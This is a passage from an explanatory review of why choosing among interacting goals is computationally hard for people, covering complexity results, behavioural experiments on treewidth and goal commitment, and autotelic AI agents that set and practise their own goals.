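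Conitzer and Sandholm also considered an agent that has to find out what situation it is in before it can act safely. It can ask only a limited number of questions, and each answer rules out some possibilities. For example, someone who wants to be certain that a goal is safe to pursue may have to rule out every way it could go wrong, using as few questions as possible. This is another form of Set Cover, in which the questions are the means and the possible problems are what they have to cover, and it is NP-hard. If the same situation can produce different answers to a question, the problem is PSPACE-hard, because the best next question can depend on the answers so far.

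These results challenge theories in which people choose goals by weighing a goal's usefulness against the thinking it requires, because a person who tried to do this perfectly could face a problem as intractable as the one they were trying to avoid. Conitzer and Sandholm suggest looking for ways to reason about one's own reasoning that are approximately right, usually fast, or suited to special cases.

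### Working out someone else's goals

Observers face a different problem, because they must use another person's actions to infer a goal that person has already chosen. *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (Blokpoel, 2010) examined models by Baker and colleagues in which an observer assumes that people plan sensibly and uses Bayes' theorem to infer their goals, much as Liu and colleagues propose that infants do. In these models, a person pursues one goal at a time, though the goal can change or have subgoals. Blokpoel showed that finding the most probable goal then takes only polynomial time.

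But people often pursue several goals at once. In Blokpoel's example, a mother hears her son's stomach rumble, then watches him reject a sour apple and eat a chocolate bar. She concludes that he was hungry and also wanted something sweet. Blokpoel proved that finding the most probable combination of goals is NP-hard if the number of goals is not limited.

The proof uses a standard NP-hard problem called 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true together. Each condition can be satisfied in up to three ways, as in "the boy is hungry, or he wants something sweet, or he is not saving his appetite for dinner". If each action makes sense only under a condition like this, the observer has to find a combination of goals that explains every action.

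Inferring a person's goals from their actions is easier when there is an upper limit on how many goals they might be pursuing, or when one explanation is much more probable than all the others. Seeing very few or very many actions doesn't make the general problem easier. The second condition, one dominant explanation, has no obvious counterpart for the person choosing a goal. A boy may struggle to decide what he wants, and then act in a way that makes his decision obvious to everyone watching.

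Blokpoel predicted that people would be slow or inaccurate when both kinds of help were missing, but did not test this. If people were fast and accurate anyway, either the model is wrong or something else makes the task manageable.

### Short lists, easy networks and endless possibilities

These theorems concern methods that must work for every possible input, including the hardest ones, as inputs grow without limit. They don't show that any particular choice is hard. The ring of five goals, for example, has only 32 sets, which a person can check by hand. Reichman and colleagues point out that people's real problems may not include the worst cases. Conversely, they add, a method that runs in polynomial time may still be too complicated for a person to carry out.

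Some kinds of conflict are easy to handle even in long lists. Suppose a student wants to attend as many one-off workshops as possible, and two workshops conflict only if their times overlap. The student can repeatedly pick the workshop that ends first and cross out those that overlap with it. This gives the largest possible number of workshops. The conflicts are easy to handle because they all come from a single timetable. Networks of conflicts that resemble trees are also easier, for people as well as computers.

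How much NP-hardness explains about why people struggle to choose goals depends on the networks of goals they actually have. Complexity theory doesn't describe those networks, so researchers would have to ask people to list their goals, the conflicts between them and the means they share, and then measure how hard it is to choose among the goals. If most lists turned out to be short or well structured, NP-hardness would explain little of the difficulty.

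Because of these theorems, anyone who proposes that people always pick the best set of goals has to explain how they do it when there are many goals that interact. One common reply is that people use shortcuts. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that if a shortcut sometimes gives a different result from the original theory's calculation, it can't be how people carry out that calculation. It is a different theory of what people choose, and they argue that researchers should state and test it as such. This is fair, but a theory of ideal choice can still be useful as a standard for measuring how far people fall short.

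The theorems also start with a finished list of goals. Most of them assign each goal a value, which leaves out the problem of circularity. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* avoids assigning an overall value to the soft goals, but its method still requires a list of them. People can add goals to their lists at any time, and the number they could add has no obvious limit. Each new candidate doubles the number of possible sets, but this isn't a useful measure of difficulty when the list never ends.

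An endless list of goals can still have a pattern that makes choosing easy, but it can also make some questions impossible to answer. Suppose a goal can be any computer program that reads a trace and returns a score. For any program M, there is then a goal that scores 1 if M would finish within as many steps as the trace has moments, and 0 otherwise. An agent can achieve this goal, by waiting long enough, if and only if M eventually finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide, for every program, whether it eventually finishes, so no method can decide, for every such goal, whether an agent could achieve it.

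Davidson and colleagues' language for bedroom games is much more limited, so this argument doesn't directly apply to it. People who invent a game may also avoid the problem by starting from something they know they can do. A child who can already throw a ball into a bin can think of throwing it from further away without a general test of which goals are achievable.

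## How do people cope with a choice they cannot solve exactly?

Reichman and colleagues tested whether choices that are hard for computers are also hard for people. They gave every problem the same number of goals, means and links, and changed only how the links were arranged. If the same choices are hard for both, people should do best when the network resembles a tree (a connected network without loops).

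*Treewidth* is a whole number that measures how far a network is from being a tree. To find it, sort the points of the network into overlapping groups and join the groups up as a tree, following two rules:

1. The two ends of every link must be together in at least one group.
2. The groups that contain a given point must form one connected piece of the tree.

Many groupings follow these rules. The treewidth comes from the one whose largest group is smallest, and it equals the size of that group minus one. A tree with at least one link has treewidth 1, and a network of n points that all link to each other has treewidth n − 1. The earlier ring of five conflicting goals has treewidth 2, because the groups ABC, ACD and ADE follow both rules.

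Low treewidth makes an exact answer easier because a person can deal with part of the network and then forget it. In the ring, B conflicts only with A and C. For each of the four combinations of choices about A and C, a person can work out whether to adopt B and write down the total. They can then ignore B and do the same for C, and so on round the ring. A ring of 100 goals has more than 10³⁰ possible sets, but a person using this method considers at most three goals at once.

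According to Reichman and colleagues, the number of steps needed to choose among means grows like 2ʷ × n, where w is the treewidth and n is the number of points. With 48 points and a tenth of a second per step, the choice would take about two and a half minutes for a treewidth of 5 and about 22 hours for a treewidth of 14.

### Twenty networks

Reichman and colleagues used 20 networks with treewidths from 5 to 14. Each network had 24 activities and 24 goals. Every activity achieved four goals, and four activities could achieve each goal. They raised the treewidth mostly by randomly rewiring some of the links in a network with a low treewidth.

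In the first experiment, 655 people recruited online each saw one network and tried to achieve all 24 goals with as few activities as possible, which is the Set Cover problem. The screen showed every link, and pointing at an activity highlighted the goals it would achieve. Participants received $1.25 and could earn a bonus of up to $2. The researchers excluded 30 people who did not achieve all the goals. Among the rest, the proportion who found a best answer fell from over 90 per cent at treewidth 5 to about 30 per cent at treewidth 14. Treewidth explained 44.9 per cent of the variation between networks.

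The second experiment used the same networks for Maximum Coverage, where participants picked five activities to achieve as many goals as possible. The third returned to Set Cover but replaced the abstract goals with common New Year's resolutions, such as getting in shape. It also listed each activity's goals in words, so confusion over the network's lines could not explain the result.

| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
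|---|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 655 | 545 | 600 |
| Correlation between treewidth and finding a best answer | −0.59 | −0.48 | −0.76 |
| Correlation between treewidth and average quality of answers | −0.44 (p = 0.053) | −0.50 (p = 0.026) | −0.60 (p = 0.004) |

Quality here means how close an answer came to the best one, so someone who used eight activities when six were enough would score 6/8. The effect on quality fell just short of significance in the first experiment but was clear in the other two.

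Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. In the first two experiments, participants rated their motivation to find the best answer at about 8 out of 9, whatever the treewidth. But they did not spend significantly longer on networks with higher treewidth or rate them significantly harder. Many may have stopped at an answer that looked good without realising a better one existed.

It is less certain that treewidth itself explains how often people succeed. In the first experiment, the average distance between points in the network predicted success slightly better than treewidth did (a correlation of 0.65). In the second, the best predictor was the number of ways to build up a best answer one activity at a time (0.73). Any set of five activities can be built up in 120 orders, so this measure depends only on the number of best answers, and people found one more often when there were more. Treewidth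 was the strongest predictor only in the third experiment. With just 20 networks, many of them related by rewiring, these measures tend to rise and fall together, so the data can't separate their effects.

People also can't be using the fast exact method, at least not in the form computer scientists use. Just calculating the treewidth took up to 40 hours for most of these networks on a cluster of powerful computers. Reichman and colleagues suggest that people use simpler methods, such as the greedy method, and that these work better on tree-like networks. Researchers could check this by running a greedy program on the 20 networks to see whether it fails on the same ones that people do.

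The most important limit comes from a follow-up experiment that Reichman and colleagues report in a note. When goals differed in value and people had to pick the five activities with the highest total value, only 7 per cent found a best answer, and treewidth no longer had a detectable effect. Real goals nearly always differ in value, so treewidth may matter mainly for problems that are otherwise simple enough that people have a chance of solving them.

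### Does a shortcut explain the choice?

Psychologists often respond to intractability by proposing that people use *heuristics*, shortcuts that work quickly but sometimes give the wrong answer. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, develop the earlier objection that proposing such a shortcut amounts to proposing a different theory of what people choose.

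In the earlier choice between a rowing club, a photography course and wildlife walks, choosing greedily leads to a different pair of activities from the pair that achieves the most goals. A psychologist therefore can't be right in claiming both that people choose greedily and that they choose the activities that achieve the most goals.

The psychologist might reply that the shortcut is nearly always right. Van Rooij and colleagues show that there are limits to how nearly right it can be, assuming that P ≠ NP:

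- **It can't be wrong in only a finite number of cases.** If it were, a programmer could store the correct answers to those cases in a table. The shortcut and the table together would be a fast exact method, which an NP-hard problem doesn't have.
- **For many problems, it can't always be within a fixed number of changes of the right answer.** If a shortcut for choosing among 24 activities were never wrong about more than three of them, a program could check all 2,325 sets within three changes of its answer and keep the best. The number of sets to check grows only polynomially with the number of activities, so this would also be a fast exact method.
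- **A toolbox of shortcuts doesn't help.** Suppose a person had ten fast shortcuts, and at least one of them was right in every case. They could run all ten and keep the answer that achieved the most goals, which would again be fast and exact.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that psychologists should change their claim about what people compute, and then prove that the new version is tractable. Saying that people settle for something "good enough" isn't sufficient. Their example is deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true together. As far as anyone knows, this is intractable even if the answer only has to be more likely right than wrong. But if each condition can be satisfied in at most two ways, a fast method always gives the right answer, so restricting the problem can help more than lowering the standard.

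The argument is sound, but like other results about NP-hardness, it concerns inputs that grow without limit. A shortcut could be right for every list of goals a person could write in a lifetime and fail only on lists with millions of entries. Van Rooij and colleagues would accept a theory restricted to short lists if the psychologist stated the restriction and showed that the restricted problem was tractable. The restriction would have to be severe, though, because in the first experiment by Reichman and colleagues, about 70 per cent of people missed the best answer at the highest treewidth, even with only 24 activities.

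### Making the best use of limited thinking

Resource rationality offers a different claim about what people compute. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose that people think in the way that makes the best use of their limited time and mental resources. Prystawski, Mohnert and colleagues (2020), in *Resource-rational models of human goal pursuit*, apply this idea to goals. In simplified form, the value of a shortcut *h* is

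value(h) = expected usefulness of the result − expected cost of the thinking

and the resource-rational shortcut is the one with the highest value among those that a human brain can carry out.

Choosing five activities out of 24 means choosing among 42,504 possible sets, but the greedy method looks at only 24 + 23 + 22 + 21 + 20 = 110 options. Suppose the best set achieves 20 goals and the greedy method finds one that achieves 18. If each goal adds 1 to the total value and each option looked at subtracts 0.001, the greedy method is worth 18 − 0.11 = 17.89, while checking every set is worth 20 − 42.5 = −22.5. A person in this position is right to use the greedy method, even though it finds a worse set.

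The theory avoids the contradiction that van Rooij and colleagues identify because it predicts whatever the shortcut produces, including its mistakes. Lieder and Griffiths also point out that the standard is attainable by definition, since it compares only programs that the same machine could run.

But even an attainable shortcut may be hard to find. Conitzer and Sandholm's proofs about thinking time suggest that finding the best one could be as intractable as the original choice, though the proofs don't cover every case.

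The usual answer is that individuals don't search for the best shortcut, because evolution and learning have already done most of the searching. That is plausible for common problems, but neither process is guaranteed to find the best shortcut. A safer claim is that people use good shortcuts for the kinds of choices they often face. The theory can also explain too much, because a researcher who sets the assumed time and effort of each shortcut after seeing the behaviour can make almost any behaviour look optimal. The theory is most convincing when researchers measure the time and effort separately, or when it predicts something new.

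### Thinking about fewer goals

*Understanding goal selection through human limitations* divides goal selection into three problems: which goals to consider, how to evaluate them and whether they are feasible. It argues that people's limited ability to solve these problems can explain the structure of goal selection without appealing to a biological reward, such as an inborn taste for learning. It also argues that such rewards cannot easily explain how quickly people re-evaluate goals when the context changes.

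Considering fewer goals saves the most work, because each goal left out halves the number of possible sets. But a person may then never think of the best goal. The goals people think of depend on recent experience, as they did for the participants who recombined the rules of board games they had just seen.

People can evaluate a goal with little computation by remembering how well similar goals turned out. Holton and colleagues describe a study in which people tended to choose goals by these remembered values, then planned flexibly how to reach them. For example, someone might choose a recipe by a favourite author because that author's recipes usually work, then plan the shopping carefully. This method works badly if circumstances have changed since the person formed the remembered values.

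Screening goals for feasibility removes those that would waste effort, but checking goals one at a time misses conflicts between them. Someone might be able to train for a marathon, learn the trumpet or renovate a house in a year, but not do all three. A person who uses this shortcut can easily adopt too many goals.

### Running a farm on an alien planet

Prystawski and colleagues studied how limited attention and planning affect people who already have a goal. Participants managed a farm on an imaginary planet, with ten rounds to bring five measurements as close as possible to a target by changing inputs such as nutrients and pesticides. Each input could affect several measurements, which also affected each other, and the screen showed all the connections. A participant's score combined the final distance from the target with a small penalty for using inputs, so lower scores were better.

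The researchers recruited 180 people and analysed the 111 who passed the attention checks and did not report misunderstanding the task. The median score was 116.0, while the best possible strategy had a median of 4.7.

They compared that strategy with several simpler ones. A player with *limited planning* takes account of every connection but only tries to get closer to the target in the current round. A player with *limited attention* ignores some connections and plans all ten rounds using the rest. Two other models combined both limits. The last two were baselines, one of which changed inputs partly at random while the other did nothing. These are the estimated shares of people whom each model describes best:

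| Model | Estimated share of people |
|---|---|
| Limited planning | 36% |
| Limited attention | 27% |
| Both limits (two versions together) | 29% |
| Baselines (two together) | 7% |
| Best possible strategy | 1% |

People also behaved in two ways that the limits predict. They typically changed two inputs in a round, while the best strategy changed four, and the size of their changes varied much more from round to round than the best strategy's did. The model with both limits also predicted that some starting positions would be easier for people, but median scores were almost the same for those positions (117.3) and the others (116.4).

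The median score was 112.0 for people best described by the limited-attention model and 161.6 for those best described by the limited-planning model (p = 0.03). This suggests that simplifying the problem and planning ahead may work better than keeping track of everything and thinking only about the next step. But the researchers did not assign people to these strategies, and better players may have preferred one of them.

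A computer can quickly calculate the best strategy for this farm, so the problem is not intractable in the sense that Set Cover is. People still fell far short of that strategy. Limits on attention and planning can therefore make a task difficult for people even when it is much easier than an NP-hard problem, and people's failure at a task is not evidence that the task is intractable.

The limited-attention model also shows why good shortcuts are hard to find. To decide which connections to ignore, the model calculates how well each simplified plan would do on the real farm. A person who could do that would have little need to simplify. The model may describe where people's attention ends up, but it does not explain how they direct it there.

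### Choosing the next subgoal

Breaking a task into subgoals makes planning easier, but it creates a new choice about where to break it. Binder, Mattar and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Select Subgoals That Balance Immediate and Future Cognitive Costs*, studied this with towers of virtual blocks. Players had to fill an outline exactly, and could not move a block once they had placed it. A subgoal was a rectangular part of the tower. Its utility was

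U = P − λ × C

where P is the proportion of the tower that the subgoal would complete, C is the cost of planning it, and λ is how much planning costs matter. The researchers estimated C by counting the arrangements that a search program examined before it found a solution. If λ is 0.1, a subgoal that completes half the tower and costs 4 has a utility of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. One that completes only 0.3 of the tower but costs 1 has a utility of 0.2, so it is the better choice.

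Binder and colleagues simulated three ways of choosing subgoals on 500 towers. The *myopic* strategy picks the subgoal with the highest immediate utility. The *lookahead* strategy picks the best pair of subgoals and starts with the first. *Full decomposition* compares ways to divide the whole tower into subgoals. The researchers limited it to three subgoals because longer sequences took too much computation.

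| Strategy | Arrangements examined per tower | Towers that ended in a dead end |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 13.6 | 68% |
| Lookahead | 9.0 | 17% |
| Full decomposition | 8.6 | not given |

The first column covers only the towers that all three strategies could finish. Without subgoals, the program examined more than 1,300 arrangements on average. Looking one subgoal further ahead prevented most of the dead ends, but the lookahead strategy evaluated about 1,141 possible subgoals, compared with 111 for the myopic one. The utility formula doesn't count these evaluations, so the figures for planning alone understate how much computation looking ahead requires.

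People can apparently judge difficulty without working out a full plan. In one experiment, participants saw two subgoals of equal size and chose the one that looked easier to complete quickly. They were right 73 per cent of the time and took 6.7 seconds on average, whereas an earlier group had needed about 10 seconds to plan one such subgoal. Screening for feasibility would require this kind of quick check, although the experiment used the pairs that differed most in difficulty.

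Two further groups of 100 people chose between two subgoals and then had to finish the tower. The subgoals were about equally large and equally hard to plan, but one would make the rest of the tower harder. In both groups, the strategies that considered later subgoals explained people's choices better than the myopic strategy, which did no better than guessing in the second group. However, about a quarter of each group reported that they rarely or never thought about future costs, and the far-sighted strategies showed no clear advantage in explaining these people's choices. Even the best models left much of people's behaviour unexplained.

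Participants in these experiments always chose between two subgoals that the researchers supplied. Outside the laboratory, people also have to think of the subgoals themselves, and the experiments do not measure how much effort that takes.

### Borrowing a goal

People can also avoid a hard choice by adopting someone else's goal, through the contagion that Molinaro and Collins describe. Someone whose friend is training for a triathlon can think of that goal without searching for it. The friend's progress is also some evidence that the goal is feasible.

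Copying other people's goals can be hard because an observer may see what someone does without knowing why, and inferring several goals at once can be intractable. A goal that suits one person can also conflict with another person's existing goals. For example, the triathlon may fit around the friend's job but not around a job with night shifts.

The evidence that people copy goals does not show that they do it to save thinking, because they may also want company or approval. Researchers could test this by giving people networks of different treewidths and letting them see which goals another player chose. If people copy to save thinking, they should copy more on the harder, higher-treewidth networks, even when the other player is a stranger they will never meet.

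### Staying with a goal to avoid choosing again

People who keep a goal don't have to face the same hard choice again tomorrow, which Holton and colleagues see as one reason people are attached to their goals. They also describe an experiment by Chu and Schulz in which adults and children who chose a goal before learning what it would require tended to keep it once they knew. The participants had not yet invested anything in the goal, so the more common explanation, the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist because they have already spent time or money, does not seem to apply.

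A committed person can also ignore a lot of information. In a 2024 experiment by Holton and colleagues, participants made gradual progress towards a goal while seeing the current values of that goal and the alternatives. These values changed independently, so switching was sometimes the best choice. As participants progressed, their choices and reaction times showed that they paid less and less attention to the alternatives, though they remained sensitive to falls in the value of their own goal. A committed person will give up a goal that is going badly but may not notice that another has become much better.

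The people most committed to their goals were also the worst at reporting details they had seen about the alternatives. This fits the idea that commitment works by filtering attention. However, we can't tell from a correlation across individuals whether people persisted because they ignored the alternatives or had already decided to persist and so stopped paying attention to them.

Holton and colleagues propose that people monitor their current goal against a threshold, such as the progress they expected to make. Foraging animals seem to do something similar. They leave a patch when it yields less than the average they remember for the area, without comparing it with every other patch. Using a threshold would let a person compare two numbers instead of choosing among every possible set of goals.

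The signal people monitor could be *goal momentum*. Aenugu (2027) developed this idea in *Building agency*, a doctoral thesis defended in May 2026, using tasks based on board games. Players freely chose goals that took many moves to complete, and could switch between them. The game occasionally made a goal less valuable to test whether players would switch. Compared with the alternative accounts Aenugu examined, momentum better explained which goals people preferred and why they persisted too long.

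In the formulation that Holton and colleagues describe, momentum is progress multiplied by the rate of progress. Here is an invented example with three goals that each take ten steps:

| Goal | Steps completed | Steps per turn | Momentum | Turns left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 3.2 |

A person who follows momentum will stay with A, although C would take less time to finish. The theory is meant to explain this kind of excessive persistence. But if progress on A slows to half a step per turn, its momentum falls to 3 and finishing it will take another eight turns. The person should then switch, and a person who follows momentum would do so. Momentum depends only on what has already happened, so a person can estimate it without planning the rest of the task. It doesn't work well for goals such as opening a combination lock, where any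 progress stays hidden until the last attempt.

Aenugu found that momentum also explained why people persist with subgoals inside larger goals, and used brain scans to look for the systems involved. If people persist with both goals and subgoals, they will tend to finish one part of a task before choosing what to do next.

Commitment can also protect a good choice from a worse one later. People tend to value a reward much more highly when it is about to arrive. In a common model, a reward of size *A* after a delay *D* is worth A/(1 + kD), where *k* measures impatience. Suppose that *k* is 1 per hour, a takeaway is a reward of size 5, and a home-cooked dinner is a reward of size 8 but will be ready two hours later. Ten hours before the takeaway would be available, it is worth 5/11 ≈ 0.45 and the dinner is worth 8/13 ≈ 0.62, so the person plans to cook. Once the takeaway is available, the values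 are 5 and 8/3 ≈ 2.7. Someone who chooses again then will switch to the takeaway, and may regret it.

### When persistence becomes a mistake

On a resource-rational view, whether to reconsider a goal depends on what a person can expect to gain and what the thinking would cost. Suppose there is a chance *q* that a better goal is available, switching to it would gain *G* after paying any costs of the switch, and finding out would cost *c*. Reconsidering is worthwhile when

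q × G > c

If reconsidering a goal has a one in ten chance of leading to a switch that gains 20, the expected gain is 2. Reconsidering is therefore worthwhile if the time and effort it takes amount to a loss of 1, but not if they amount to a loss of 5. Time and money already spent affect this calculation only where they have brought the current goal closer, which reduces the gain from switching.

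In many laboratory tasks, the values of the alternatives are on the screen and *c* is close to zero. People who persist lose points, so by the standard of the task they are making a mistake. Holton and colleagues suggest that they may be applying a habit that works well elsewhere, where information is hard to get and abandoning a plan can let down other people. This explanation could be right, but it could also be used to excuse almost any stubbornness. Researchers can test it, though, because it predicts that commitment should be stronger when there are many alternatives, when information is hard to get and when temptations are likely. Holton and colleagues list it as an open question whether people adjust their commitment in this way.

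Persistence can also be a mistake when a goal stops serving its original purpose. Holton and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who observed that people take up a sport for reasons such as exercise or company, but want to win once the game has started. Wanting to win is useful because players can use that goal to decide what to do next, which they can't do with "have fun with friends". But a player who carries on with a bad injury, or ruins a friendship over a disputed point, is pursuing the win at the expense of their original reasons for playing. Players can't detect this problem by checking their progress, because they may be winning.

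Giving up can be a mistake too. Holton and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people who found it easier to let go of goals generally had less stress and better wellbeing. Among people at risk of depression, however, letting go more easily was associated with more depressive symptoms, possibly because depression itself makes people give up goals too readily. Holton and colleagues also describe a study in which people with more apathy, a general loss of motivation, persisted too long with a sequence of actions, so what looks like determination may only be a failure to stop.

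## How do artificial agents set goals for themselves?

To build an agent that sets its own goals, researchers have to specify things that theories of human goals can leave vague, such as where the next goal comes from and how the agent can tell that it has succeeded. They usually program the agent to keep each goal for one episode, a stretch of behaviour with a limited number of steps, and then pick another, whereas people can decide for themselves when to give up on a goal.

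Some artificial agents set their own goals and reward themselves for reaching them. Colas and colleagues call these agents *autotelic*, from the Greek words for self and end. In another kind of artificial curiosity, agents earn extra reward for finding something new or surprising. These agents explore, but they have no goal because they don't represent an outcome in advance.

### One turn of the loop

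Imagine a robot that is learning to throw a ball in the child's bedroom. In the general design that Colas and colleagues set out, it repeats these steps:

1. **Propose.** The robot has a *goal space*, the set of goals it can represent. Here that could be every spot in the room where the ball might come to rest.
2. **Choose.** A sampling rule picks one of these goals, such as a spot on the top shelf.
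3. **Act.** The goal-conditioned policy takes the spot and the current state as inputs and produces the throw. The robot stores each step in its memory.
4. **Score.** A function compares the result with the goal. It might return 1 if the ball stops within 10 centimetres of the spot and 0 if it doesn't.
5. **Learn.** The robot draws a batch of steps from memory, including old ones, and adjusts its policy to earn more reward.
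6. **Update.** The robot revises its estimate of how it is doing on each goal, which changes what the sampling rule will pick next. More advanced agents also revise the goal space or the scoring function.

Mannella, Santucci and colleagues (2018), in *Know Your Body Through Intrinsic Goals*, built an agent that forms its own goals and chooses among them. It controls a simulated flat body with a torso, two arms and 30 touch sensors. At first the arms move mostly at random, and the agent sorts the resulting touches into up to 25 types, each of which becomes a possible goal. An attempt succeeds when it produces a touch of the type the agent was aiming for. The agent prefers goals on which its recent success has differed from its predictions, and the researchers use this difference as a measure of improvement. In 20 simulations of 8,000 trials each, the agent learned to touch the different parts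 of its body.

This agent keeps sorting touches as it practises, so a goal's meaning can change while the agent is learning to reach it. Mannella and colleagues reduce this problem by slowing changes to a goal as the agent gets better at reaching it. They offer the model as a hypothesis about how babies learn about their bodies, but did not test it against rival explanations.

### Turning a miss into a success

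Early in training, the scoring function returns almost nothing but zeros. A robot that throws at random will rarely hit a chosen spot on the top shelf, and it can't learn much from a long run of identical failures. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) addresses this with *hindsight relabelling*, which stores each attempt twice: once with the original goal, and once as if the agent had been aiming for the outcome it reached. The paper gives the example of a hockey player who shoots to the right of the net. The same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player can learn from it how to hit that spot.

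In their simplest test, the agent sees a row of 0s and 1s, flips one digit at a time and has to match a target row. It gets −1 for each step that doesn't reach the target and 0 for a step that does. Suppose it starts at 0000, its goal is 1110, and it flips the first, fourth and second digits:

| Step | Row after the step | Reward with the original goal, 1110 | Reward with the new label, 1101 |
|---|---|---|---|
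| 1 | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1001 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1101 | −1 | 0 |

All three steps look equally bad under the original goal, but under the new one they are an example of how to succeed. Changing the goal afterward is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent takes, but not what those actions do to the row. Flipping the second digit would have had the same result whatever the goal. Because the policy takes the goal as an input, what it learns about reaching 1101 can help it reach 1110.

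A standard learning algorithm solved rows of up to 13 digits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. A row of 50 digits has more than a thousand trillion possible states. Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and pick up an object, and showed that policies from the simulation could work on a physical robot.

More relabelling isn't always better. Vazaios et al. (2025), in *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, added relabelling to AlphaZero, a method best known for learning chess and Go. The agent struggled to learn from rare rewards when it had too few relabelled examples, but forgot past experience and became less stable when it had too many. Luck can also mislead the agent. If a draught blows the ball onto the desk, relabelling treats the throw as a good way to get it there.

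The new label is not a goal in Elliot and Fryer's sense, because the agent was never committed to reaching 1101. Relabelling lets the agent learn more from each attempt but does not determine what it should attempt next.

### Choosing what to practise

Many autotelic agents choose goals by learning progress, as some people seem to. CURIOUS, which Colas and others built in 2019, grouped its goals and favoured the groups where its performance was changing fastest. A common version of the rule first measures *absolute learning progress* (ALP), the size of the change in the agent's chance of success *C* on goal *g*:

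ALP(g) = |C_now(g) − C_before(g)|

It then chooses among *n* goals with probability

P(g) = ε/n + (1 − ε) × ALP(g) / ΣALP

where ε is the share of choices that the agent makes at random, and the sum runs over all the goals. Here is an invented example with five goals and ε = 0.2:

| Goal | Success before | Success now | ALP | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the bin from one step away | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 4% |
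| Hit the bin from across the room | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 57% |
| Land the ball on the desk | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 31% |
| Make a tossed coin land heads | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 4% |
| Make the ball rest on the ceiling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4% |

The robot rarely chooses the coin, the ceiling or the goal it has already mastered, because it isn't getting better or worse at any of them. It does go back to the desk, because it is losing a skill there.

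The robot in the example knows its true chances of success, but in practice it has to estimate them. If it compares its last ten coin tosses with the ten before, the two success rates will differ by chance by about 18 percentage points on average, almost as much as the real improvement on the far bin. With 100 tosses in each set, the average difference falls to about 6 points, but an agent with thousands of goals doesn't have time to try each one 200 times.

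In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) had an agent predict its success on each goal from what it had learned about similar goals. The agent is a small language model, with 248 million parameters, that acts in a text world called Little-Zoo, where it can move to objects, pick them up and put them down. Each goal combines an instruction, such as growing a lion, with a starting scene. Many combinations are impossible because the scene lacks something necessary, such as water.

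The researchers gave the agent 25,000 goals, of which 80 per cent were impossible. 16 per cent involved picking things up, 3.2 per cent growing plants, 0.7 per cent growing herbivores and 0.1 per cent (about 25 goals) growing carnivores.

A separately trained version of the language model reads a goal and predicts the agent's chance of success. The system estimates progress by comparing this predictor's current predictions with those of its older versions, even for goals the agent has never tried. If the agent gets better at growing one plant, its predicted success on similar plants can rise too.

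Gaven and colleagues trained agents for 500,000 episodes, with eight runs for each method. MAGELLAN was the only method to reach 90 per cent success in every category without an expert sorting the goals in advance. An agent that tracked each goal separately never mastered the carnivore goals, probably because 500,000 episodes allow an average of only 20 attempts per goal. An agent that tracked groups of goals defined by an expert learned faster than MAGELLAN, but the expert had put all the impossible goals in one group, which made them easy to avoid.

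On goals outside the training set, MAGELLAN's predicted success rate was off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the expert groups and 0.53 for separate tracking, which assigned every new goal a success rate of 0. For carnivores, MAGELLAN's error was 0.30. Separate tracking had no error there, but only because the agent trained with it failed every time.

In the run the researchers examined closely, MAGELLAN also placed a few carnivore goals among the impossible ones. Before an agent's first success, a hard goal can look the same as an impossible one, and the agent may find it only through random choices. With ε at 0.2, a random choice would select a carnivore goal about once in 5,000 episodes. A person might rely on latent learning progress here, but in 2024 Molinaro and colleagues knew of no artificial agent that used it to choose goals.

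Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from their small model and controlled world to open-ended learning in the real world. Their agent also chose from 25,000 goals that the researchers supplied and did not generate any of its own.

### Where the candidates come from

An agent that generates goals needs a source of candidates and some way to check whether it has achieved them:

| Source | What represents the goal | How the agent checks success |
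|---|---|---|
| States it has visited | Target features, such as the ball's position | Measures the distance to the target |
| A generative model trained on those states | A point in the model's compressed code, often standing for an image | Measures the distance within that code |
| A language model's proposals | A sentence, or code that defines a task | Uses the environment, a learned judge or a program |
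| Reward code from a language model | A program that computes a reward | Runs the program |

An agent that chooses goals from states it has already visited can reach them at least sometimes, but it can't aim for anything new. A generative model, which learns to produce examples like those it has seen, can generate new goals of a familiar kind. GoalGAN, from 2018, trained such a model to generate goals that the agent reached some of the time. But according to Colas and colleagues, agents using either source still only sample goals within the range of what they have already encountered.

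Language can help an agent set new goals because words can be recombined. IMAGINE, an agent from 2020, found templates in the sentences it had learned and recombined their parts, so it could pursue goals it had never experienced. It learned its scoring function from descriptions of its own exploration.

Later systems used larger language models for more of this work. OMNI (2023) used one to choose interesting tasks from those an agent could learn, and its successor OMNI-EPIC (2024) used language models to write new tasks as code. Eureka (2023) automated the writing of reward functions but not the choice of goal. People chose the task and supplied the measure of success used to select the best reward function. A language model wrote several reward functions for a simulated robot, software trained a policy with each one, and the model revised the code using the results.

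Any of these checks can be wrong. A model that compresses pictures of the bedroom might keep almost no information about a small ball. It would then represent a ball in the bin and a ball beside it almost identically, and the agent would reward itself even when it missed. A check written as a program is more precise but can still have loopholes, as throwInBin does.

### A model that sets its own puzzles

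Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, limited the risk of wrong judgements by restricting goals to puzzles a computer can check. One language model both sets the puzzles and solves them. Each puzzle involves a Python program, an input and an output. For example, if the program doubles a number and adds one, the input 3 gives the output 7. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs.

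For the first two kinds of puzzle, a round of training goes like this:

1. The model reads some of its earlier puzzles and writes a different program and input.
2. Software runs the program. It rejects any program that fails, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs on two runs.
3. The model attempts the puzzle several times, and software checks each answer.
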